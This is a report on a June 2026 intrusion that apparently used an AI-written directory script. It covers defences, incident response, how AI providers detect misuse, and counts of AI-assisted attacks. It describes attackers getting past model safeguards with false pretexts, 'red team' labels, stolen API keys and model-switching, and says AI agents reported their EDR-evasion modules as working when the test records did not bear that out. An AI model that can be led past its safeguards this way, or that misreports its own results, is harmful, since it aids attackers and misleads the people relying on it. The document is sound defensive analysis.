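Credential stuffing means trying stolen usernames and passwords on login pages to see which ones work. On 25 July 2026 Huntress noticed such a campaign against VPN and firewall accounts on SonicWall equipment. According to Huntress' *Widespread SonicWall Credential Stuffing Campaign* (2026), the attackers got into 92 accounts at 30 organisations in three days, working from five internet addresses.

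Huntress saw the attackers do nothing after logging in, and concluded that they were using software to check which passwords still worked. Someone with a list of confirmed logins can come back later or sell it, and whoever uses it doesn't need to guess passwords. In one case, attackers had already targeted the same four accounts on 22 May, nine weeks earlier. Huntress does not say whether anyone changed the passwords in between.

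Other intruders have gone further the first time they logged in. Cybersecurity Help's *Over 100 accounts compromised in widespread SonicWall SSLVPN campaign* describes attackers using more than 100 stolen SonicWall accounts in 16 networks in October 2025. Some disconnected soon after logging in, while others scanned the network and tried to get into Windows accounts.

Nothing public links these campaigns to the June intrusion, and Huntress does not name the victim's VPN product. But a similar campaign is an ordinary way the intruder could have obtained a working password beforehand.

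### A second factor on the VPN

If the VPN at the architects' practice required a code from the bookkeeper's phone as well as her password, the thief would probably get no further than the login page. This control would have stopped the June intrusion earlier than any other, provided Huntress is right that the intruder came through the VPN. The drawbacks are mostly inconveniences, as forty people have to set up an app, logging in takes a few seconds longer, and the technician has to deal with lost phones.

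This control, generally called multi-factor authentication (MFA), often fails because it does not cover every account or login method. In one campaign Huntress describes, attackers made 81 million login attempts against Microsoft cloud accounts in two weeks and got into 78 of them. They used an outdated login method that poorly written access rules had left open, even where MFA was on. At the practice, the gap might be an old account that the technician created for a supplier and forgot.

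Intruders can also attack the login equipment. Huntress reports that some exploit a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler gateways to steal session tokens. These tokens prove that a user has already logged in, so an intruder who has one doesn't need to enter a code. TechCentral.ie quotes a Rapid7 researcher on intruders who broke into SonicWall gateways and collected MFA seeds, the secrets a phone app uses to calculate its codes. A victim of that attack has to replace the seeds as well as the passwords.

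### Limits on Remote Desktop

By default, a Windows server accepts Remote Desktop logins only from administrators and members of a group called Remote Desktop Users. The account in the June case therefore probably had administrator rights, or someone had given it this access. The bookkeeper can open payroll files from her own laptop, so she doesn't need to log in to FILES1's desktop. The practice could remove her from Remote Desktop Users and accept Remote Desktop connections only from the technician's machine.

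That costs almost no money, but the technician can no longer fix FILES1 from whatever computer is at hand. The limit tends to weaken as exceptions are added, such as one for a supplier who needs access for a week and keeps it for years. An intruder with enough rights can also remove the limit. Huntress describes one who got in through a flaw in a web application, turned on RDP and created new administrator accounts.

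Blocking RDP would have slowed the June intruder but might not have stopped them, because someone connected to a VPN may be able to query the domain controller, DC1, directly. NCSC New Zealand, the government's cybersecurity agency, recommends dividing networks into segments. The practice could then let VPN users reach the shared folders and little else. However, laptops still need to contact DC1 to check passwords, so the technician cannot block access to it completely.

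### Restrictions on which programs may run

Windows can block any program that is not on an approved list. Such a list on FILES1 would have stopped both s5cmd and SharpShares from starting. The script is harder to block because the technician needs PowerShell. Windows can restrict unapproved scripts to a limited form of PowerShell, but that form still allows many ordinary commands, so parts of the script might have worked.

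This control takes the most work of the five, because someone has to identify every legitimate program and update the list whenever software changes. It is much easier on a file server, which runs the same few programs for years, than on forty laptops.

Administrators often save work by approving every program in a folder. They may approve C:\ProgramData this way because some legitimate software runs from it, but the June intruder put their tools there. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to change the list of approved programs.

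### Limits on outbound transfers

FILES1 needs to contact only a few internet addresses, perhaps just those for updates and backups. A firewall that blocks the rest would stop s5cmd from reaching Amazon. The technician first has to find out which addresses the server contacts, and will probably block an update or two by mistake.

The rule is weakest if the practice keeps its backups with Amazon. Amazon's customers share storage addresses, so allowing those addresses also allows connections to the thief's bucket. Limiting the rule to a single bucket needs equipment that can see which bucket a connection is for, and encryption can hide that.

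A speed limit is another option. As an illustration, a limit of 20 megabits per second would let a thief take only 3 GB in 20 minutes, but a full backup of 400 GB would need about 44 hours. Neither measure covers files copied through the Remote Desktop window, which can share the clipboard and drives of the user's own computer unless an administrator turns that off.

Organisations that have bought EDR may neglect such controls. Reed (2025) reports that a CISA team simulated an attack on an American critical infrastructure organisation and found that the organisation relied heavily on EDR and lacked network-level protection.

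### Permissions on shared folders

Strict permissions leave a tool like SharpShares less to find. If only the architects can open "Drawings", a thief with the bookkeeper's password can copy the payroll files but not the drawings.

Someone has to decide who needs access to each folder, and review those decisions when people change jobs. In practice, staff keep their old access, and a technician under pressure gives everyone access to a folder to end a complaint. An administrator's account can usually override the permissions. Since the first files stolen in June seem to have come from the server the intruder was already on, tighter permissions might not have prevented that theft.

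### The British statement on good practice

On 24 November 2026, three officials of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and wrote that good practice could prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen".

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) ends the quotation at "best practice". *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) includes the rest of the sentence, which adds "zero trust" and the diligent use of technical controls. Zero trust means checking every request for access, even from inside the network, which is a large project for a firm with one technician.

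The officials were writing about agent frameworks, whereas the June intruder appears to have worked by hand. Their point still applies because they found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and a stolen password is one of those. But the press accounts don't include the number of incidents or which control would have stopped each attack, so "nearly everything" is a judgement by experienced officials that outsiders cannot test. The officials also called the frameworks noisy and warned that future ones might not be.

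The statement describes only past attacks. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the British government's AI Security Institute. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), but faster updates do little against an intruder with a valid password.

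### The time budget

NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that an intruder will get in. The defender then has to cut off the server before the data leaves.

Suppose the alert fires as soon as the script begins to query the directory. An analyst takes 15 minutes to decide that the alert is real and 5 minutes to isolate the server by cutting its network connections. The server is then offline 20 minutes after the script started. The June intruder deployed s5cmd after about 30 minutes, so the defender has about 10 minutes to spare.

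If the alert fires only when s5cmd starts, the transfer can run for 20 minutes under the same response, with 15 minutes for triage and 5 for isolation. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 0.125 GB per second, so about 112 GB can leave during triage (0.125 × 900) and 150 GB by the end of isolation.

The response times and connection speeds below are illustrative, and only the half-hour gap comes from the June case.

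| What triggers the alert | Server isolated, minutes after the script starts | Transfer time | Data at 1 gigabit per second | Data at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script's queries, at once | 20 | None | None | None |
| The script's queries, 15 minutes late | 35 | 5 minutes | 38 GB | 3.8 GB |
| The transfer tool, at once | 50 | 20 minutes | 150 GB | 15 GB |
| The script's queries, two hours late | 140 | 110 minutes | 825 GB | 83 GB |

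Transfers are usually slower than the connection allows, especially with many small files. That gives the practice little extra time, because its contracts and payroll might fit into 5 GB.

The early alert is harder to judge, but *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the American standards agency NIST, advises organisations to try to find incidents early because the damage may be much larger by the time the signs are obvious.

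The 15-minute figure for triage also leaves out any wait before somebody starts. An organisation with 100 alerts a day would need 25 hours to give each one 15 minutes. If a lone analyst took them in order of arrival, the June alert could easily wait past the half hour. NIST says that responders should not handle incidents first come, first served, and suggests ranking them by factors such as the importance of the machine and the stage of the attack. An alert about bulk queries from a server that holds payroll records should therefore go near the front of the queue.

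Sometimes nobody looks at the alerts. CISA (2025) reviewed a break-in at a US federal agency that did not check its EDR alerts continuously and had never tested its response plan. The intruders got in on 11 July 2024, and the EDR product detected one of their tools four days later. According to Anvilogic, a security company that quotes the review, the agency missed that alert and the intrusion went unnoticed for three weeks.

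The practice has nobody on duty at night. It could pay an outside company to watch its alerts, or let software isolate FILES1 automatically. Automatic isolation removes the 15 minutes of triage but also acts on false alarms. If a false alarm takes FILES1 offline for 20 minutes during the working day, forty people lose more than 13 hours in total. At three in the morning it would disrupt almost nobody, so the practice could switch on automatic isolation only outside office hours. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon has warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, but a fixed rule that disconnects one server is much simpler.

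### The order of response

Somebody needs the authority to disconnect FILES1 without first finding the owner of the practice, or the 5 minutes can become an hour. NIST suggests naming a lead for each incident and calling in an outside response company where appropriate. The practice should arrange that help in advance, because some security companies are now turning clients away for lack of capacity (Kobie, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also recommends keeping offline copies of the plan and contact details. Staff could not open a plan stored only on FILES1 once it was isolated.

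NIST also tells responders to weigh a quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. In a theft like the June one, an attacker sending data out at 1 gigabit per second can take another 7.5 GB for every minute responders spend watching. That is a reason to act in the following order.

1. Isolate the server. Many EDR products can cut a machine off from everything except the investigators' own connection. That is better than switching it off, which erases whatever is in its memory.

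2. Disable the account and end its VPN session. Disabling an account does not reliably close sessions that are already open, which is why the server comes first. Until the account is disabled, though, the intruder can try the same password on another machine. Some VPN equipment keeps its own list of users, and the technician then has to block the bookkeeper there too.

3. Preserve the logs. The technician should copy the PowerShell log from FILES1 along with the records of the VPN, the firewall and DC1, and keep the script, the tools and the output folder. This has to happen before anyone cleans or rebuilds the server. It can wait a few minutes, because a log normally takes hours or days to overwrite its old entries.

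4. Establish what left. Suppose the firewall shows that FILES1 sent 3 GB to an unfamiliar destination, while "Drawings" holds 400 GB and "Payroll" 200 MB. Most of the drawings cannot have gone, unless they left by another route, but the entire payroll could have. Unless other records show which files the intruder copied, the practice should assume that it did. It should also assume that the intruder has the script's list of staff email addresses, and warn people about convincing fake messages.

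5. Look for the same credentials elsewhere. The technician searches for other logins by the bookkeeper's account, then for other accounts that logged in from the intruder's internet address. The SonicWall attackers had an average of three accounts in each organisation, so resetting one password may leave two more that work. In its SonicWall advice, Huntress tells victims to reset every secret on the affected device, including the password the firewall uses to look up users in the directory. They should then bring services back one at a time and watch for the intruder's return.

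## What the provider of the AI model could have noticed or refused

If an AI wrote the June script, the provider (the company running the model) may have had a chance to interfere before the intruder used it. The provider would have received the request for the script and returned the code. Nobody has published that exchange or named the model, so outsiders can only infer what a provider might have seen in such a case.

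### Two identical requests

Suppose an insurer asks the architects' practice for an inventory of its network, and the technician asks a chatbot to "write a PowerShell script that lists every user, computer and group in our Active Directory, saves the lists as CSV files and zips the folder." Someone who has bought the bookkeeper's password could type the same request, including the word "our".

A model that receives only this sentence has no basis for helping one person and refusing the other. Their next messages could also match, because a faulty script may produce the same error for both. Security specialists call such a request dual-use because it serves legitimate work and attacks equally well.

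The provider can't tell from a chat whether the user is the technician, who has the practice's permission, or the thief, who doesn't. Asking for a reason helps only if people answer truthfully. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes users who gave Google's Gemini model false pretexts, and Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker's toolkit labelled "red team", as if it were for authorised tests.

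### Refusing, or watching the account

A provider could refuse all such requests. If 10,000 people asked for a directory listing in a month and 10 of them were intruders (both figures are invented), a blanket refusal would turn away 9,990 people with a legitimate task, and the 10 intruders could still download SharpHound.

Refusing a request hinders legitimate users much less when the request has few honest uses. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic now blocks prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data exfiltration, on its most capable models as the request comes in. The June script did neither. The operator had s5cmd for copying data, so they didn't need to ask a model for code to do it.

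A provider can learn more from an account's activity over time than from a single sentence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that Google had noticed APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sending Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws, which few administrators would do. The material people paste can also reveal that they are attackers. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a case in which an attacker's request for coding help exposed their control servers, which helped Google disrupt the operation.

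The June operator might have left a similar trail. Error messages from a directory script can contain the domain name, so an account that pastes errors from a different company every week deserves a closer look. But a contractor who looks after twenty small firms would produce the same pattern, and an operator who opened a new account, got the script working and left would give the provider little to notice.

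Suppose that a monitoring system using account history flags 9 of the 10 intruders and only 1% of the honest users. It flags about 109 accounts, of which roughly one in twelve belongs to an intruder. Somebody then has to read the conversations of about 100 honest users, which may include server names, internal code and staff lists. Some organisations would forbid their staff to use a chatbot if its provider might read such conversations.

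### Verifying users

Providers can also reserve sensitive help for users who have verified their identity. Anthropic handles higher-risk dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, so that network defenders can keep using its models for that work. This suits a security company that applies once and then uses the model every day.

Verification suits the technician at the practice less well. Someone who fixes printers, creates accounts and occasionally needs a list of users may have no security qualification to show, and won't wait for approval to finish a routine task. A provider that required verification for every directory script would burden small organisations most. Guru and colleagues do not say whether a plain listing script counts as higher-risk.

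Verified access is also a target for attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes groups that tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

### Banning accounts

A ban ends an intruder's access, but usually after the provider has already supplied some of the help. In June, the operator would still have had a finished script if the provider had banned the account a week after the request. A provider can also ban the wrong person, such as a contractor in the middle of a migration, who would lose saved conversations as well as the tool.

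Bans are even less useful when attackers use stolen access. Programs access a model by sending an API key, a secret code that identifies a paying customer. Anthropic describes an activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month using only stolen keys, and an extortion crew that used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. SecurityBrief US reports a Google case in which an intruder in a company's cloud account switched on AI services there and used them at the company's expense.

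If a thief used the practice's own key, the provider's records would show the practice asking about its own directory. The provider could cancel the key once somebody noticed the theft, but the practice's software would then stop working until the technician installed a new key.

### Sharing findings with defenders

Providers and security companies each hold evidence that the other lacks, and the two sets of evidence can be combined. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts whose users were trying to develop malware. OpenAI found that technical traces from its investigation overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix, which had seen phishing attacks against diplomatic missions in South Korea.

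A provider can help by sharing what it finds even when its own model played no part. In May 2026 Google described criminals who planned a large-scale attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that they had found and exploited the flaw with AI, but did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. Google told the tool's maker, and that warning may have prevented the attack.

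In the June case, each provider could search the conversations it still holds for the script's title. A match from before 3 June would identify an account and could show whether a model wrote the script or repaired it. Finding nothing would prove little, since the provider may have deleted the conversation or the operator may have used another model. Huntress does not mention contacting any provider.

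Such a search queries the stored chats of every customer. Searching for one exact title intrudes only slightly on their privacy, but it would intrude more if investigators asked for everyone who had requested a list of users.

### What the providers have published

Anthropic (2025) reported an early case of AI doing a programmer's work for a criminal, in which someone with little coding skill built ransomware. Other cases in the August 2025 report included a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards.

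OpenAI published similar cases in 2025. *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a cluster of Russian-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine Windows malware and debug code in several languages. In October the company banned accounts that were working on a remote-access trojan and programs for stealing passwords. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links these accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel that those groups used.

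OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. That figure includes scams and covert political campaigns, and a network can have any number of accounts, so readers can't infer from it how many people had asked for malicious code.

The best numbers come from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had identified the accounts. The analysis included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so Anthropic banned more than 832.

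| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% (560 accounts) |
| Hiding or disguising files and code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Attacks on Active Directory were notably rarer in this data than in real intrusions. Attackers may seldom ask for help with them, perhaps because free tools already exist. Or they may ask often, but in requests that look like the technician's. Anthropic could count only people it had caught, and an operator who asked for one listing script would have been hard to catch. Account discovery, the category that includes listing a network's users, became 8.9% more frequent between the first and second halves of the year, while building malware and other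 tools in advance became 12% less frequent.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over the same period. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The September 2026 report adds cases in which the AI carried out much of the attack. In several, groups of agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, searching for weaknesses, breaking in and stealing data from multiple victims in parallel. Google reported similar developments. According to CyberInsider, one criminal used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, though Google had not yet seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws from start to finish without human help.

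In October 2025, OpenAI saw that attackers were still adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster and were not gaining new abilities from its models. A year later, Anthropic also found no entirely new techniques, but thought the economics had changed because one person could now run campaigns that used to need a team. The June script fits OpenAI's description better.

None of these reports measures how much misuse a provider misses. Anthropic says that its September cases are the most notable ones and aren't typical, and Google's May report gives no total for the accounts it disabled. A provider also sees only the work done with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that attackers may use different models at different stages. If the June operator got the script from one company's chatbot and the repairs from another's, neither company saw both conversations.

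### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the files that make up a model, and anyone with a suitable computer can then run it. Requests to a model run this way don't go to a provider, so no provider has an account to watch or ban, or stored conversations for investigators to search. The developer can train the model before release to refuse certain requests, but cannot withdraw the copies afterwards or stop people from altering them.

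Writing a directory script does not require the best model available. If the researchers who studied the TA547 attack were right, a model from early 2024 could already write working PowerShell for criminals. Downloadable models have improved much since then, so the June operator could have used one to write the script without any company seeing the request.

Even if the operator used a downloadable model, they may not have run it on their own machine. Many people use such models through a hosting company, which can see what they ask. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) found that attackers using one framework mostly chose Chinese models, partly for their lack of visible safeguards, but this doesn't show how many ran those models on their own machines. Criminals may also be wrong about who can see their requests. In February 2026 Google Threat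 Intelligence Group described underground AI services that claimed to be independent but relied on commercial models, whose providers could cut them off.

### How strict the safeguards should be

The argument for stricter safeguards is strongest when the attacker is a beginner. In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Someone who has just bought a password and has never heard of SharpHound might give up after a refusal, while a more experienced intruder would find another route within minutes. If enough attackers give up that easily, a safeguard can be worth having even if it stops no one else.

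Anthropic's September report contains some evidence that strong safeguards work. All the hacking cases in it involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have stricter protections. But attackers could use the other Claude models instead, so the stricter protections may have moved the misuse without reducing it. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of Fable or Mythos.

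The argument against refusing such requests is that defenders need the same code. An analyst testing an organization's alarm for bulk directory queries has to run a script that makes such queries, and a chatbot is a convenient place to get one. Defenders also have fewer alternatives when a model refuses, because the analyst may be allowed to use only the chatbot the organization has approved, while an intruder can try other models until one answers.

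The weight each argument deserves depends on the request. Blocking requests for ransomware hinders defenders little because it has few legitimate uses, and a beginner can't easily replace the model's help. Directory listings have thousands of legitimate uses, and free tools produce them better, so refusing to write the June script would mostly have burdened people like the technician. A provider could do more against such an intruder by keeping records for a limited time and searching them when an investigator provides a script.

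## Judging how typical the case is

A reader cannot tell how common AI-written scripts are, because Huntress did not publish how many intrusions involved one or how many intrusions there were altogether. It also does not say how many intrusions it handled in June, or in how many of those it recovered a script and looked for signs of AI, so the June script could have been one of hundreds that month or the only one.

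### Why published cases are a poor sample

Huntress recognised the script as AI-written largely because the intruder had left the title and the example server name in it. If the intruder had taken a minute to delete them, the script would have been much less remarkable, and Huntress might never have written about it. Published cases therefore come disproportionately from careless operators.

The public evidence can be the same whether half of intruders use AI or only a tenth do. Suppose 200 intruders each break into one company in a month, and 100 of them use a script from a chatbot. Only 20 of those 100 leave obvious traces, and half of their 20 victims keep PowerShell logs, so investigators recognise 10 AI-written scripts. Now suppose only 20 of the 200 intruders use a script from a chatbot, but all 20 leave obvious traces. If half of their victims keep PowerShell logs, investigators again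 recognise 10.

Prompt logs record what people typed into AI tools, so they are better evidence of AI use than the style of the code, but they can have the same bias. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' computers. Talos could read them only because, as Biasini puts it, "actors make mistakes". Biasini found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI, with novices getting limited tools and experts getting sophisticated ones. If experts make fewer mistakes, they are underrepresented in the logs, and AI may be doing more for the best attackers than the sample suggests.

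Security firms also choose which cases to publish, and because they gain from publicity, they are more likely to write about a break-in with an AI-written script than about the same break-in with SharpHound, which would be routine. Press coverage and marketing also tend to exaggerate the findings. IT Security Guru reported that Huntress saw the June script as a sign of a "meaningful shift", although Huntress had written that AI was not changing the game in that incident. Sophos (2026) promoted its AI security report in July by saying the threat is "in the here and now", but its review of a year of casework found only three cases of attackers using AI.

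Warnings can also help to sell products. Microsoft published a long warning about an AI attack tool, and four days later *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) promoted a Microsoft product as a defence against it. The warning may still be accurate.

### What Sophos and Symantec counted

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives the most transparent count. It covers the company's managed detection and response (MDR) service, in which Sophos staff watch customers' systems and deal with attacks. The count runs from 2 July 2025 to 29 June 2026, which includes the date of the June intrusion.

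| Step in the review | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cases that Sophos had tagged for AI involvement | 86 |
| Removed: harmless AI developer tools that set off alarms | 25 |
| Removed: an AI keyword appeared only incidentally | 27 |
| Confirmed as attacks involving AI | 34 |
| Added from analysts' own investigations | 4 |
| Total | 38 |
| Attackers abused AI products, brands or supply chains | 35 |
| Attackers used AI themselves | 3 |

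Of the 86 tags, 52 (60 per cent) were wrong. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives one reason. Coding agents on customers' machines install software and try other approaches when something fails, and this can trigger detection rules meant to catch intruders.

In 30 of the 38 confirmed cases, the attackers offered fake AI software rather than using AI to write an attack, and 26 cases used the name of Anthropic's Claude as bait. If an architect at the practice searched for Claude, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed what it offered, Sophos would count the infection as an AI case even if a person had written all the malware.

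Searching by tag found none of the three cases in which attackers used AI. All three were among the four cases that analysts added by hand. Sophos does not explain how it assigned tags, but the 27 incidental matches suggest that keywords played a part. A directory script written by a chatbot may not name any AI product, so a search based on these tags could easily have missed the June script.

The evidence in the three cases varies. In one, Sophos recovered the source code of a custom remote-control program and its development history, which showed changes from a human account and one called "claude". This is much better evidence than Huntress had. Another case involved a toolkit that an attacker had built with AI agents. In the third, a ransomware attack, AI use is only a possibility. The signs included a PowerShell command with comments narrating each step, and ransomware so crude that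 it encrypted its own ransom note. Sophos warned against treating those signs as proof.

The three cases are 8% of the 38 AI-related cases. Calculating their share of all intrusions would require the total number of MDR cases, which Sophos does not give. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* mentions more than 625,000 customers in connection with Sophos's wider report. That figure is not a substitute for that total, because most customers presumably had no intrusion to investigate.

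Symantec's count looks very different. The company said in *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, published on 12 November 2026, that it had investigated "dozens" of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September. It didn't give an exact number or a total for all attacks, with or without AI.

The dates could explain much of the difference. If "dozens" means 24, Symantec saw about four AI-assisted attacks a month over six months, which is 16 times Sophos's rate of three a year. But the two periods overlap only in May and June. If 13 of the 24 attacks took place in September, the other 11 were spread over five months, or 2.2 a month, about nine times Sophos's rate. Symantec would then have seen four or five attacks in May and June, so the gap would nearly disappear if Sophos's three cases all fell in those months too. Sophos does not date them closely enough to check.

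The customers may explain some of the remaining difference. Sophos counted only attacks that hit customers of its MDR service or that the service's analysts found, and MDR staff may stop an intruder before the intruder reveals much about their methods. Symantec does not say how many organisations its figure covers.

Differences in definition probably matter less than they seem to, provided the reader compares Symantec's dozens with the right number from Sophos. Symantec included the retailer attack because comments in the code read like a model's reasoning, and Sophos accepted its doubtful ransomware case on similar grounds. The comparable Sophos number is three rather than 38, because the other 35 cases are of a kind that Symantec was not describing.

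Neither count shows how common intrusions like the one in June are. Together they make a rise during the summer of 2026 plausible, though Symantec may also have become better at recognising AI use.

### How much of the work the AI did

A count also gives one copied script the same weight as a largely automated attack. The June case is easier to understand when compared with others in which AI did different amounts of the work.

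| Case | What the AI did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| The June script | Wrote or repaired one script, probably before the break-in | Ran the script and apparently carried out every other step |
| The American retailer, September 2026 | Suggested commands during the attack | Probably carried results to the model and commands back |
| The toolkit that Sophos found | Helped to build and test tools in the attacker's own laboratory | Directed the work and reviewed the tests |
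| The 3AM ransomware attack, September 2026 | Probably rewrote commands that had failed | Probably chose the tasks |
| ARTEX and similar frameworks, since August 2026 | Planned and carried out many of the steps | Chose the target and the goal |

The rows do not form a strict scale, because more use of AI does not always mean that AI had more influence on an intrusion. The toolkit's builder used several agents, but they did not work on any victim's systems. The attackers who broke into the retailer may have used only a chat window, but the model seems to have helped them get past an obstacle in the retailer's network.

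Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) appeared on 2 June, the day before the intrusion that Huntress investigated. It describes an attacker who used AI agents, at least one of them running Claude Opus 4.5, to develop nearly 80 modules meant to evade EDR products. The agents reported that almost all of the modules eventually worked, but the test records do not necessarily support that claim. Sophos found the toolkit because one of the attacker's test machines was registered in a customer's account and set off alerts, so this discovery also depended on a mistake.

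The toolkit also had a panel for exploring Active Directory, which is what the June script did. According to Sophos, the panel took each next action from a fixed list, like ordinary automation, rather than having a language model decide. The attacker therefore had several AI agents available but did not rely on one to map a directory.

Compare the Cloud misreported the location of this laboratory, writing that the attacker had deployed 12 AI agents "inside a victim's network". Sophos describes virtual machines on the attacker's own device, though it did link the work to known ransomware and data theft.

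In the 3AM attack on British schools, Baciu found signs of a model at work during the intrusion itself. The retries were evenly timed, and the attacker made numbered revisions of the same script and contacted the backup software in a way that did not match its maker's documentation. A model writing from memory could make that mistake, but so could a person. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker used public tools and ones built into Windows. Bitdefender had not investigated a mixed operation of this kind before.

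Baciu divides attacks into "AI-generated", in which a model writes the malware; "AI-assisted", in which people build tools with a model's help; and "AI-operated", in which AI runs the intrusion. The June case is AI-generated under this scheme. Symantec, however, uses "AI-assisted" for an attack in which someone consulted a model while inside the network, so adding the two companies' figures for "AI-assisted attacks" would combine different kinds of attack.

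### The FBI alert on ARTEX

ARTEX is an agent framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, so the June intruder cannot have used the public version. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

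On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, governments and hospitals, and that in some intrusions they had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports the same figure from Canadian officials, for access to cloud systems in incidents they had handled. The two statements may concern the same intrusions. Neither can be used to estimate the average time, since we don't know how many cases "some" refers to.

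Huntress measured the half hour in the June case from one tool to the next, not up to any gain in privileges, so that figure is not comparable with the three hours here.

The FBI also cited researchers who had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles by early November. A console is the page used to control a copy of the software, and it is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a higher count from The Hacker News, which reported 8,427 consoles seen between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the software.

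The higher figure covers nearly six months and could include the same console twice if its address changed. Neither figure shows how many attackers use ARTEX, because researchers and authorised testers run it too, one criminal can run several copies, and careful criminals will hide their consoles from the internet. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) found more than 700 reachable copies of another framework, PentAGI, and that count has the same limitations.

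ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects one. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, particularly its Flash family, were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that analysts examined. The FBI cites their capability, low price and lack of visible safeguards. If the analysts reached those copies because their operators had left them open, the finding applies best to careless operators.

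The FBI's alert says that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas of a cloud service. The copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dated 19 November, instead has "attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. The wording needs checking because attempted sign-ins can fail, so the number of actual victims could be far smaller.

### Microsoft's account and the December warnings

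Microsoft's reporting on attackers' use of AI agents changed quickly. In March 2026, it described this use as early experiments that it had "not yet observed at scale". By November, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that a criminal group it calls Storm-3358 had begun using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, named six groups, including the Chinese state-backed group Salt Typhoon. According to Microsoft, the six groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing.

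In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), released on 1 December, CISA similarly found that the frameworks increase speed and scale but leave attackers' techniques unchanged. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

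Other governments reported the same development in late November. According to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks assisted by an AI agent, and Italy described agents that compromised large numbers of systems within hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already reported a marked rise.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks but gives no number of incidents. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the people responsible. Skinner also explains that US agencies now use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence under an executive order,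 so searching these documents only for "AI" may miss references to "SI".

The agencies that issued these warnings have no product to sell, and they agree that attacks with agents have become a serious problem, but they do not provide a rate. The closest figure comes from incident response firms, which told Reuters, in a report Greig repeats, that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than last year. If AI had caused every additional breach, it would account for between 23% (30 of 130) and 50% (100 of 200) of the new total. The share that AI caused could be lower, because other things may have contributed to the increase, while the share in which someone used AI could be higher, because an intruder can use a chatbot in a break-in that would have happened anyway.

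The sources agree less about who benefits. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. But some of the groups Microsoft named are experienced, and Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums are still looking for tutors to teach them to run the frameworks. Gray expects hosted, pay-per-use services to remove that difficulty.

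### Reading the June case in December 2026

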